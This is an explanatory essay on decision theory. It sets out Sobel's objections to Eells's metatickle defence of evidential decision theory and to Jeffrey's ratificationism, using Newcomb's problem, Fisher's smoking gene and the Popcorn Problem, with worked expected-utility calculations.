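# Sobel's objections to Eells's metatickle defence and Jeffrey's ratificationism

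## Newcomb's problem and the two theories of choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are rival accounts of rational choice. Under both, an agent chooses the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. EDT uses the probability of each state of the world given the act, so an act can rate highly merely because it is evidence of a good state. CDT uses the unconditional probabilities of states that the act cannot influence, so it counts only what the act would bring about.

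The two theories agree on most everyday choices. They seem to disagree in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, and in medical cases with the same structure, where a hidden condition such as a gene causes both an act and an illness. Many philosophers think that EDT recommends the wrong act in such cases, and two of them, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, tried to correct it without bringing causation into the theory. Eells argued in the early 1980s that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires would avoid the error. Jeffrey, who had founded EDT in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), proposed choosing only acts that one would still endorse after deciding on them. Jordan Howard Sobel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, replied between 1986 and 1994 that neither proposal works in general. He mainly objected that both looked promising only because their defenders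 had concentrated on problems in which one act is better whatever the facts.

### Desirability and causal expected utility

Take a choice between two acts, A₁ and A₂, when the world is in one of two states, S₁ or S₂. Let D(A & S) be the value of the outcome when the agent performs A and the state is S. The desirability of an act, V, is then

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × D(A & S₂).

Here P(S | A) is the probability of the state conditional on the act, which Jeffrey's theory defines as P(S & A) divided by P(A). The agent must therefore assign probabilities to her own acts, a requirement that matters throughout the dispute. Huttegger (2023) points out in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that in the framework standard in economics, she has preferences among acts but assigns probabilities only to states. Conditional probability also measures evidence, and one event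 can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, though the first toss does not affect the second.

Causal expected utility, U, has the same form with unconditional probabilities in place of conditional ones:

U(A) = P(S₁) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂) × D(A & S₂).

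This formula works only if the act cannot influence the states. Suppose a student takes "I pass" and "I fail" as her states. Studying is a nuisance either way, so U computed over those two states would wrongly favour not studying, even though studying helps her to pass. David Lewis's remedy was to let the states describe how outcomes depend on acts, for example "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not". Nothing she does now changes which of these descriptions is true, and her unconditional probabilities for them reflect her opinion about what studying would achieve.

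The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who compared the two quantities in 1978. V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how well the act serves the agent's ends. When the act gives no evidence about the state, P(S | A) equals P(S) and the two formulas give the same number.

### A predictor who is right nine times in ten

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, and knows that the predictor is reliable.

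| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right nine times in ten, whichever choice the agent makes, and let dollars measure value. The probability of the million is then 9/10 given that she takes one box and 1/10 given that she takes both. Huttegger works out the desirabilities:

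V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

EDT therefore favours taking one box by a wide margin. It would still favour one box with a much less accurate predictor, because with these payoffs V is higher for one box whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

For U the agent needs only her unconditional probability that the million is there, which we may call p:

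U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The utility of taking both boxes is exactly 1,000 higher than that of taking one, whatever p is. But p depends on what the agent expects to do. If she thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, p is 0.5, and the utilities of taking one box and taking both are 500,000 and 501,000. If she is almost certain that she will take both, p falls to about 0.1, and the utilities fall to roughly 100,000 and 101,000.

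The choice of states needs care here too. One could describe the same problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The formula for U then gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, the same figures as V. But the agent influences whether the prediction is right, because the prediction has already been made and switching her choice would make a correct one mistaken. CDT therefore can't use these states to compute U in this simple way.

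### Dominance and screening off

Taking both boxes is a dominant act, one that does better than every alternative in every state. For example, a bet that pays $10 on heads and $5 on tails dominates a bet that pays $8 on heads and $4 on tails. Nozick presented his problem as a conflict between the principle of choosing dominant acts and the principle of maximising expected utility, which most philosophers then understood in Jeffrey's way.

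That presentation changed after Robert Stalnaker suggested, in a 1972 letter to Lewis, computing expected utility from the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took one box, the million would be there". Since the agent's act does not affect the prediction, the probability that the million would be there is the same whichever act she chooses, and maximising expected utility now agrees with dominance. Gibbard and Harper developed the suggestion, and the conflict became one between the older conception of expected utility, V, and the new one, U. Sobel (1986) argued in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that once the question is whether to maximise V or U, it no longer matters that the act with the higher U in Newcomb's problem is also dominant. He thought others had missed this. The problem would distinguish the two conceptions just as well if V and U picked different acts and neither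 act were dominant.

Because taking both boxes is dominant, an agent could be badly wrong about p, the probability of the million, and still rank the acts correctly by U. Without a dominant act, the ranking can depend on the probabilities of the states, so any method that changes those probabilities before the decision may also change which act it recommends. Sobel's best-known example, the Popcorn Problem, is a case of this kind.

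The argument also depends on the notion of screening off. A fact C screens off an act A from a state S if, once C is known, A gives no further evidence about S, that is, if P(S | C & A) = P(S | C). The same relation holds between events of any sort. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

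Huttegger applies this to Newcomb's problem with a literal tickle, which the agent feels in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. If she notices the tickle, she is certain of the million whatever she then does, so V is 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both. If she notices its absence, the values are 0 and 1,000. In either case EDT recommends both boxes, without appealing to causes. Real agents feel no such tickle, but Eells's idea was that knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, can have the same effect.

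### Five ways to respond

Sobel began his paper with a list of replies to Newcomb-like challenges, ordered from denying that there is a difficulty to giving up EDT. He used Jeffrey's theory throughout to represent all versions of EDT, assuming that the differences among them do not matter here.

The first charge on the list is that the problem is incoherent or irrelevant. Isaac Levi's version of the incoherence charge was that an agent who is still deliberating has no degrees of belief about what she will do, so neither P(A) nor the conditional probabilities in V would exist. James Joyce has answered that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including her own acts. As for irrelevance, predictors of this sort may never exist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists more ordinary cases with the same structure. One is a prisoner's dilemma between two people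 who think alike, where each player's cooperation is a sign of the other's but does not cause it. Sobel dealt with this family of replies in a separate paper.

The next response, which Sobel called stonewalling, is to accept that EDT recommends taking one box and say that this is the correct choice. The usual argument is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, since each person who left with $1,000,000 could have left with $1,001,000. In *Taking Chances*, Sobel maintained this answer even for a predictor who cannot err.

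The third response is Eells's. He accepted that taking both boxes is right and argued that an ideal agent who properly applies EDT, unrevised, will reach that conclusion. The fourth is Jeffrey's, a conservative revision of EDT that still uses no causal notions. It replaces the rule of maximising desirability with a rule about which decisions an agent could ratify, and it adds one new element, the decision as distinct from the act that follows it. The fifth response, Sobel's own, is to replace EDT with CDT.

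Sobel criticises only Eells and Jeffrey, but if either of their proposals succeeded, a theory of choice could give the causal answers without referring to causation, and the case for CDT would be much weaker. Jeffrey wanted such a theory. He did not want to defend taking one box, and *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for the reissue of Eells's book *Rational Decision and Causality*, records that he thought CDT gave the right answer. Sobel could therefore argue against both men from premises they shared. The same arguments have little force against someone who is content to take one box, because their standard for EDT is whether it matches the causal verdict.

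### Sobel and the history of the criticisms

Sobel (1929–2010) came to decision theory from ethics. His doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, *What If Everyone Did That?*, dealt with moral arguments that appeal to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. He taught at Toronto from 1969 until he retired in 1995. His friend Wlodek Rabinowicz, also a decision theorist, considered his version of causal decision theory unsurpassed and ranked it with those of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Brian Skyrms (Rabinowicz 2010, *In memoriam*).

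In that version the outcomes are whole possible worlds. The utility of an act is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's value multiplied by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. Sobel then proved theorems about when coarser states can replace worlds without changing the result, which is the difficulty that "right prediction" and "wrong prediction" raised above. His reading of "would come about" required that a world not already actual be a causal consequence of the act. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, argues that this requirement either makes no difference or leaves the probabilities adding up to less than one. The objections to Eells and Jeffrey do not depend on this dispute, because they use cases in which the state is plainly beyond the agent's influence, and the main versions of CDT agree about those cases.

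Sobel first set out the criticisms together in a ten-page conference paper of 1986, which treats Eells and Jeffrey in turn. A version about twice as long followed in the journal *Synthese* in 1988. Eells replied there the next year in *The Popcorn Problem*, which maintains that Sobel's main example is not a genuine counterexample. By then Eells had more than one argument for his position, and Sobel (1991) took up the second in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action Newcomb problems, and metatickles*. He argued that even ideal agents who attend to their own states of mind would choose differently under EDT and CDT in some problems without a dominant act. He also argued that two such agents, one following each theory, could want different things to be true in cases where someone else acts or nobody does. Sobel thought this relevant if a theory of rational choice ought to fit into a wider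 theory of rational desire.

Sobel (1994) collected his essays on rational choice in *Taking Chances*. Part II (chapters 2 to 7) is titled "Problems for Evidential Decision Theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel discusses Eells's account of deliberation as a process in chapter 2, "Newcomblike problems", which has the same title as a long article he published in 1990. Chapter 11, on maximisation and the stability of decisions, is in Part III with his work on CDT. In an earlier paper with the same title, *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason*, Sobel asks whether the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs and preferences just before she acts or on those she has at the time of acting. This question is close to Jeffrey's concern with how an act looks to someone who has already decided on it, though Sobel's direct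 attack on Jeffrey's rule is in the 1986 paper.

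## Eells's metatickle defence

The best-known medical Newcomb problem comes from a real dispute. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines its carriers to smoke and makes them prone to lung cancer, so that smoking is a sign of the disease but not a cause of it. Fisher was wrong, but a smoker who believed him would face the kind of choice that divides EDT from CDT. Jeffrey supplied numbers for such a smoker in *Decision*.

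She gives a probability of 0.3 to having the gene. She thinks that carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2, and that for everyone else the figures are 0.5 and 0.01. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers run the same risk. Her probability of smoking is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, and her probabilities of cancer given each act are

P(cancer | smoke) = (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.62 ≈ 0.093

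P(cancer | quit) = (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.38 = 0.025

She enjoys smoking a little and dreads cancer a great deal. These desirabilities reproduce Jeffrey's results:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 100 | 1 |
| Quit | 95 | 0 |

V is then about 90.8 for smoking and 92.6 for quitting, so EDT recommends quitting by a margin of 1.8. Yet smoking is dominant, since it is better by 5 if she escapes cancer and by 1 if she does not, and she believes quitting would do nothing to protect her. As Jeffrey put it, smoking on Fisher's hypothesis is "bad news for smokers but not bad for their health". CDT uses her unconditional probability of cancer, 0.067, for both acts and favours smoking by 4.7.

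### From the tickle to the metatickle

Suppose the gene also produces a craving that all and only carriers feel. A smoker who feels it knows she has the gene, and her risk of cancer is 0.2 whether she smokes or quits. V is 80.2 for smoking and 76 for quitting. If she feels no craving, her risk is 0.01, and V is 99.01 for smoking and 94.05 for quitting. Smoking has the higher V either way, just as taking both boxes did for the agent with a tickle in her finger.

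But a gene could work without producing any distinctive feeling, so Eells relied on the metatickle, which he thought every sophisticated agent could consult. Eells (1982), in *Rational Decision and Causality*, argued that EDT gives the same prescriptions as CDT in general, and not only in the alleged counterexamples. Knowing her own beliefs and desires need not tell the smoker whether she has the gene. Applied to her case, his premises are:

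1. If the gene leads a rational agent to smoke, it does so by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which smoking is the best act.
2. The agent believes that the gene works in this way.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.

Let R be a full description of those beliefs and desires. Since the gene has no other route to the act, she thinks that two people who share R are equally likely to smoke even if only one of them has the gene:

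P(smoke | gene & R) = P(smoke | R).

By Bayes's theorem, screening off holds in both directions, so

P(gene | smoke & R) = P(gene | R).

Once she knows R, then, smoking gives her no news about the gene. Fisher's hypothesis makes smoking relevant to cancer only as a sign of the gene, so smoking gives her no news about cancer either. She has a single probability of cancer, x, whichever act she imagines performing, and

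V(smoke) − V(quit) = (100 − 99x) − (95 − 95x) = 5 − 4x.

Since x cannot exceed 1, smoking leads by at least 1.

The metatickle can do this while leaving her quite unsure about the gene. For example, the gene might affect taste, so that 90 per cent of carriers like smoking, as do 50 per cent of other people, and people nearly always follow their taste. If a woman finds that she likes smoking, her probability of having the gene rises from 0.3 to about 0.44, and her probability of cancer rises to 0.093. But given that she likes smoking, quitting would not be a sign that she lacks the gene. V(smoke) is still 90.8, while V(quit) has dropped from 92.6 to 86.2.

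A craving removes the evidential link between smoking and the gene by settling whether she is a carrier. Knowledge of R removes it because, among people who share her beliefs and desires, carriers and non-carriers smoke equally often, so the gap between 0.9 and 0.5 that made smoking a sign of the gene is absent.

Eells treated Newcomb's problem in the same way. As Huttegger explains the idea, something about the agent's mind must let the predictor forecast her choice, and this feature has the same role as the gene. If it affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what those are, then she assigns the same probability to the million being in the box whichever choice she imagines making. V then equals U, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, with the same $1,000 advantage as in CDT.

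The step from the gene to cancer assumed that smoking and cancer are independent given the gene. Eells relied on this pattern, called a conjunctive fork, in 1982. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), he and the philosopher of science Elliott Sober did without it, replacing the defence's assumptions about the nature of causality with assumptions about rational deliberation.

### Recalculating as inclinations change

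It is unclear whether R describes the beliefs and desires the agent starts with or ones she forms while deliberating, and Huttegger regards Eells's loose treatment of this question as the most glaring gap in the argument. Jeffrey answered it in his own 1981 version by saying that an agent acts on the probabilities and desirabilities she has at the end of deliberation, so an act that looked informative at the start may give her no new information by the time she performs it.

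Eells built a model of the process in 1984. As Sobel summarises it, the agent calculates the desirabilities of her acts and inclines tentatively towards one of them. She then recalculates in light of that inclination and adjusts it to fit the result. She repeats this until her desirabilities, her probabilities for acts and states, and her inclinations stop changing. Eells maintained that by then her acts would be probabilistically independent of any state she believes they do not influence.

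With Jeffrey's figures, the process might go like this. The smoker's first calculation favours quitting, and she notices that she is inclined to quit. This inclination is itself evidence about the gene. If it is as good a sign as quitting would have been, her probability of cancer falls to 0.025 at once, and actually quitting would give her no further evidence. She recalculates with 0.025 for both acts, finds smoking ahead by 4.9, and becomes inclined to smoke. She may take this new inclination as a bad sign and raise x, her probability of cancer, but smoking's advantage of 5 − 4x stays positive whatever the value of x, so she has no reason to change her mind again.

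This story depends on her inclination giving her all the evidence that the act would have given. If she kept 0.093 and 0.025 as her conditional probabilities, every recalculation would put quitting ahead by the same 1.8. Eells's claim that deliberation ends in independence is therefore substantive, and Skyrms and Huttegger later examined it with more exact models. The 1984 version does offer an account of how an agent might come by her self-knowledge, since she can learn about her attitudes by observing what they incline her to do.

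### How well must she know her own mind?

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, doubted that practical rationality obviously requires such awareness. Someone might choose sensibly given her desires while being mistaken about what some of them are. More recently, *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* has argued that people are not perfectly reliable at identifying their own degrees of belief, their utilities or even the acts open to them. Eells had considered part of this difficulty, and his book distinguishes conscious from unconscious beliefs.

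In Armendt's statement of the defence, an agent need only be "fully-enough aware" of her attitudes. How aware she must be depends on how closely she expects her act to follow them. Suppose the woman whose gene would work through her taste is only 95 per cent sure that she likes smoking, and that people act against their taste one time in twenty, for reasons unconnected with the gene. Quitting would then leave her only 50 per cent sure that she likes smoking, and smoking still has the higher V, by about 1.4. But if people act against their taste only one time in a hundred, quitting would be strong evidence that she never liked smoking, and quitting has the higher V, by about 0.8. The more reliably an agent acts on her desires, the surer of them she has to be. Eells's ideal agent is very reliable, so her self-knowledge has to be nearly perfect.

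*Decision Theory Without Luminosity* may offer a way round this. It proposes that agents should maximise expected utility conditional on their actual decision-situation, including features they are uncertain about. Such a rule might give Eells the screening off he needs without the premise about self-knowledge, because R would enter the calculation even if the agent had not recognised it. She could still misapply the rule by misreading her own desires.

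### Other routes from the cause to the act

The gene might not work through beliefs and desires. It might weaken a smoker's will, so that she reaches for a cigarette after deciding to quit. Her act would then be evidence of the gene however well she knew her beliefs and desires. Eells and Sober replied that an agent who expects her act to fit the correlation however she deliberates should not apply decision theory to her problem. That is plausible when the gene makes deliberation pointless. Armendt objected that the gene could bias her conduct by much less than that. The defence therefore also requires that slips between decision and act be random.

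A common cause might also affect how the agent reasons. Suppose Newcomb's predictor relies on whether people follow EDT or CDT, and an agent is unsure which she follows. Her choice would then inform her about the prediction even if she knew all her beliefs and desires. Eells can exclude this case because his agent is rational and knows that her choice depends only on her attitudes and on rational deliberation. But she must then know her decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires.

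Jeffrey came to doubt that the smoker has a decision to make. In *Decision* he holds 0.9 and 0.5 fixed while she deliberates. Her probability of smoking can then rise to 0.9, if she becomes sure that she has the gene, or fall to 0.5, if she becomes sure that she lacks it, but she can never make herself certain to quit, because she is only discovering the odds her genes have already set. Jeffrey concluded that smoking and quitting are not options for her, though he still thought smoking preferable as an outcome, and he extended his scepticism to Newcomb's problem. On Eells's premises, by contrast, 0.9 and 0.5 describe a population, and an agent who knows R should stop applying them to herself. If the gene influences her by giving her reasons, she can still weigh those reasons and act on them.

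Paul Horwich and Arif Ahmed, among other philosophers sympathetic to EDT, have also discussed the limits of the metatickle argument, though neither needs it to succeed. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich (1985) held that EDT and CDT agree in normal circumstances, so intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. He rejected CDT on other grounds, such as its relative complexity. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed considers the tickle defence alongside the medical cases. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on that part of the book, he accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. EDT recommends cooperating in these cases, which is not obviously wrong, so an evidentialist can accept the result. Eells had a harder task because he wanted EDT to match CDT everywhere.

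### Less sophisticated agents

Sobel also objected that most smokers are not ideal agents, even if every premise of the defence holds for agents who are. He took this point from Eells, who had written that a decision theory should preferably apply to "less sophisticated agents" too. A smoker who never examines her desires still has conditional probabilities of 0.093 and 0.025, so EDT still recommends quitting, whereas CDT recommends smoking without requiring any introspection. Sobel suggested that Jeffrey moved from defending EDT to revising it partly because the defence was limited to ideal agents.

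Eells's answer was that CDT needs metatickles as well. Armendt discusses a simple example that Eells devised with William Harper, in which a reliable predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose act C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If p is the agent's probability that the predictor forecast C, then U is 1 + 4p for A, 3 − p for B and 2 + 2p for C. CDT recommends B when p is below 1/3, C when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A when it is above 1/2. If p is 0.6, A looks best. But an agent who notices that she is about to choose A should conclude that the predictor probably did not forecast C, so her p drops close to 0 and B looks best. An agent who starts at 0.4 leans towards C, which raises p and makes A look best. Leaning towards A then lowers p and leads her to B. Only B still looks best to someone who expects to choose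 it. Eells and Harper thought B was the correct choice and criticised CDT for sometimes recommending A or C.

Armendt disagreed, arguing that an agent who learns something by watching herself deliberate should use it in the way CDT prescribes. If she has learned nothing this way, she should act on the probabilities she has, and take A if p is 0.6. This seems right, and it means that CDT and EDT are not in the same position. The unreflective agent who takes A does the best she can by her own estimate of the facts, whereas the unreflective smoker who follows EDT gives up something she enjoys while believing that this will do nothing for her health.

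In 1986 Sobel granted, for the sake of argument, that deliberation of Eells's kind ends with acts independent of states. He then asked which act the agent would prefer at that point if neither was dominant. His case against Eells did not rest on unreflective agents or on doubts about self-knowledge.

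## The Popcorn Problem and the replies to it

A woman in a cinema badly wants some popcorn, but she is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so she has decided to stay in her seat. She also believes that the word POPCORN!!! flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. She considers herself highly suggestible and is nearly sure that she will change her mind and go to the lobby only if this signal moves her. Her going would therefore be an almost certain sign that there is popcorn, but it would not cause there to be any.

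Sobel described the outcomes in this case only as very good, very bad, bad and so-so, and the probabilities only as nearly 1 or nearly 0. The values below are illustrative.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Let her probability of going be 0.02, and her probability of popcorn 0.95 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays. Her unconditional probability of popcorn is then 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.029, and

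V(go) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9

V(stay) = 0.01 × (−2) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.02

U(go) ≈ 0.029 × 10 + 0.971 × (−10) ≈ −9.42

U(stay) ≈ 0.029 × (−2) + 0.971 × 0 ≈ −0.06

EDT recommends going and CDT recommends staying. Neither act is dominant, since going is better by 12 if there is popcorn and staying is better by 10 if there is none. If p is her probability of popcorn, U(go) exceeds U(stay) by 22p − 10, so CDT would also recommend going if p were above 5/11 (about 0.45).

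### Independence without a dominant act

Sobel granted that acts would be independent of states by the end of deliberation. V then equals U, and Eells concluded that the rational act must have the highest V. Sobel objected that this follows only when the rational act is dominant. Otherwise, whether it has the highest V depends on the value at which the probabilities settle, which independence does not determine.

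Sobel thought that deliberation in the popcorn case would settle on the wrong act. The woman's first calculation favours going by about 9. Because she sees herself as committed to maximising desirability, she becomes more confident that she will go. If her conditional probabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.01, raising her probability of going to 0.5 raises her probability of popcorn to 0.48, and raising it to 0.99 raises the probability of popcorn to 0.94. Each recalculation again favours going. Sobel supposed that if deliberation then makes popcorn independent of her act, its probability would be close to 1 whether she went or stayed. If it is 0.95, V is 9 for going and −1.9 for staying. She no longer treats her act as evidence of popcorn, but she still goes, even though a few minutes earlier she was nearly sure there was none to buy.

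David Lewis had conceded to Eells that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected only that a theory of choice should also serve less rational people. Sobel's objection goes further, because the woman in the cinema can be as rational and self-aware as Eells's defence requires.

Once her probability of popcorn has reached 0.95, however, CDT also recommends going, by the same margin of 10.9, so the two theories' initial disagreement has disappeared by the end of her deliberation. A follower of CDT with the same initial opinions would lean towards staying, become still more confident that there was no popcorn, and stay. Sobel's complaint must therefore be about how the follower of EDT came to expect popcorn.

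### Is her inclination evidence of the signal?

She came to expect popcorn by treating her growing inclination to go as a sign that the signal was on. As Sobel tells the story, this looks like a mistake. Her inclination came from a calculation based on opinions she already had, which would have come out the same whether or not the signal was flashing. If I stands for her inclination, then P(I | popcorn) = P(I | no popcorn), and by Bayes's theorem her probability of popcorn should stay at 0.029.

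A causal diagram makes the point easier to see. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recommends such diagrams as more intuitive than counterfactual conditionals, though it still describes EDT and CDT as often in conflict. In a diagram of the popcorn case, arrows run from popcorn to the signal and from the signal to her going, and a separate arrow runs from her calculation to her going. If she knows that her calculation is moving her to go, her going is no longer evidence of the signal. The probability of popcorn given that she goes then falls to about 0.03, so EDT recommends staying.

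A defender of Eells could turn this into a dilemma for Sobel. If the agent's inclination is good evidence of popcorn, by the end of her deliberation she has good reason to expect popcorn, and she should go according to both CDT and EDT. If it is not, and she understands her own deliberation, she will not raise her probability of popcorn, and she should stay according to both theories.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Suppose she has concluded that she should stay. Calculation would no longer explain her going, so if she went anyway, the most likely explanation would again be the signal. The probability of popcorn given that she goes then rises back towards 0.95, and according to EDT she should again go. She might keep changing her mind indefinitely and never reach the steady state that Eells's account requires.

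Sobel also mentioned a different basis for the same probabilities. The manager might be a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn according to his predictions, to sell as much and waste as little as possible. Here her calculation could well be evidence, because the manager may have predicted her choice by predicting how she would reason. If she concludes that she should go to the lobby, she has some reason to think that he foresaw this and that popcorn is waiting. Sobel's verdict that staying is the only sensible choice is therefore less obvious here than in the version with the signal.

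### Eells's reply and Sobel's further cases

In 1989 Eells denied that the Popcorn Problem was a genuine counterexample, defending both EDT and his theory of how an agent's probabilities change as she deliberates. One possible ground for the denial is an argument he and Sober had made earlier, that decision theory is unsuitable for an agent whose act will fit the correlation no matter how she deliberates. They allowed that suitability might be a matter of degree, and held that CDT outperforms EDT only to the extent that decision theory is unsuitable for the agent.

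The subliminal signal is a weak influence of this kind. On the figures above, it would move her about two times in three when there is popcorn, but she thinks popcorn very unlikely, so she gives only about a 2 per cent probability to its making her go. It would be strange to tell her that this makes deliberation pointless. Armendt objected more generally that even if suitability comes in degrees, EDT still fails in problems where standards of rational choice are appropriate to some degree, perhaps a considerable one.

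In 1991 Sobel granted that Eells's conclusion was plausible for ideal agents who attend to their metatickles. He objected to Eells's second argument for it, again using problems without a dominant act and adding cases in which the person has no choice to make.

Newcomb's problem provides a simple third-person case. Suppose a friend wants the agent to end up as rich as possible and is waiting to hear what she chose. News that she took one box is worth 900,000 to him, and news that she took both is worth 101,000. If his desires follow V, he hopes she took one box, and if they follow U, he hopes she took both. Knowing his own beliefs and desires doesn't help him, because they had no part in causing her choice. The agent's metatickle may screen off her act for her, but he doesn't have access to it. If she is ideal in Eells's sense, she takes both boxes, while a friend whose desires follow V hopes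 she took only one.

Nobody makes a choice in a non-action case. Suppose that Fisher's gene gives people a white streak in their hair instead of leading them to smoke, with the same probabilities as before, and that a woman would enjoy the streak as much as Jeffrey's smoker enjoys smoking. V is 90.8 for having the streak and 92.6 for not having it, so she should hope not to get it if she goes by V. She should hope to get it if she goes by U, because it would please her and has no effect on her risk of cancer. No metatickle arises, because she does not deliberate about whether to have the streak.

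An evidentialist can question Sobel's assumption that a theory of choice should fit into a wider theory of rational desire. It's natural to hope for good news, and the friend's hope that she took one box does not seem foolish even to someone who would take both. Frank Ramsey, whom Huttegger quotes, held that a person's present choice is irrelevant to any past event from her own point of view, though it can still be a sign of the past for other people. On this view, we should expect agents and onlookers to differ. The third-person and non-action cases count against a general theory of desire based on V once the metatickle is unavailable, but they do not show that Eells's ideal agent would choose wrongly, which is why Sobel needed the non-dominance cases.

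### Skyrms's Nice Demon

Skyrms (1990) proved in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that no reasonable model of deliberation can guarantee that V and U converge by the time an agent acts. In his example, a demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform and has arranged to reward her if the prediction is right, and she is certain that it is. Each cell of the table gives a payoff, followed by her initial probability for that combination of act and state.

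| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 (0.9) | 0 (0) |
| Act 2 | 0 (0) | 2 (0.1) |

V is 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, so EDT recommends Act 2. U is 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2, so CDT recommends Act 1. As in the Popcorn Problem, the two theories disagree, EDT recommends the act that the agent starts out nearly sure she will not perform, and neither act dominates the other.

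The theorem concerns deliberation that ends with the agent certain of one act. Skyrms required that the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, since otherwise a model could make V and U coincide by having these probabilities jump at the last moment. He also required coherence, meaning that nobody who knows how the agent's opinions will change can offer her a series of bets that she considers fair but that is bound to lose her money. He proved that under these conditions no model makes V and U coincide in the limit for every coherent set of initial probabilities.

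The proof depends on the two zeros in the table. At the start she would give away, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong. If deliberation later raised the probability that he is wrong to 0.05, she would pay five cents to buy the bet back, and would have lost five cents for certain. So the zeros have to remain. Given either act, she stays certain that the demon predicted it, and V stays at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2 until she makes up her mind. If she becomes certain of Act 1, U is 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2, whereas V is still higher for Act 2. If she becomes certain of Act 2, U is 0 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. The figures still differ, but the two theories rank the acts in the same order.

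Skyrms compared limits because V is undefined for an act whose probability has fallen to zero. He acknowledged that Eells and Jeffrey could reply that the special kind of rational agent they had in mind should not be allowed such initial probabilities, which the proof does rely on. In the popcorn case the figures are 0.95 and 0.01, and coherence alone does not stop these from moving together, so the theorem does not settle Sobel's example.

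Another kind of self-knowledge does not remove the conflict in all cases either. Suppose an agent facing an infallible Newcomb predictor knows in advance that her final choice will maximise U, and knows how she would break a tie. She could not end up certain of taking one box, because taking both would then have a U $1,000 higher. She must therefore be certain from the outset that she will take both, so V is undefined for taking one box and cannot conflict with U. This argument fails for the Nice Demon, because each act has the higher U for an agent who is certain she will perform it. Skyrms concluded that for agents with this self-knowledge, the hard cases for EDT are those like the Nice Demon, not Newcomb's problem.

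### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Skyrms's interest in deliberation began, as Harper recounts in *Dynamic Deliberation*, with a challenge to Eells and Jeffrey. In Skyrms's 1982 model, an agent's probability of choosing an act rises whenever that act has the higher V. Skyrms also assumed that the evidential link between act and state weakens as the agent becomes certain what she will do. In Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs, V favours one box as long as the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both by more than 0.001. An undecided agent therefore starts to lean towards one box, but her growing certainty shrinks this difference. When the difference reaches 0.001, the two acts have equal V and her probability of taking one box stops rising. She is then almost sure that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian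 doubts".

Eells responded in 1984 by adding the agent's sense of urgency to his account, which would push her out of such indecision. Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates is not part of her preferences, and that Eells had therefore in effect produced a new decision theory instead of defending EDT.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for the acts but changes the other assumption, so that the probabilities of the million given each act move towards each other throughout deliberation, however certain the agent is about what she will do. When the acts are tied but still carry evidence about the million, she keeps examining her attitudes, and any further narrowing of the difference between these probabilities puts taking both boxes ahead. Huttegger also assumes that a correlation does not return once it has gone. On these assumptions, deliberation always ends with her taking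 both boxes, except from a few special starting points in some versions. EDT then agrees with CDT in Newcomb's problem for a wide class of models, which is an advance on Eells's informal account.

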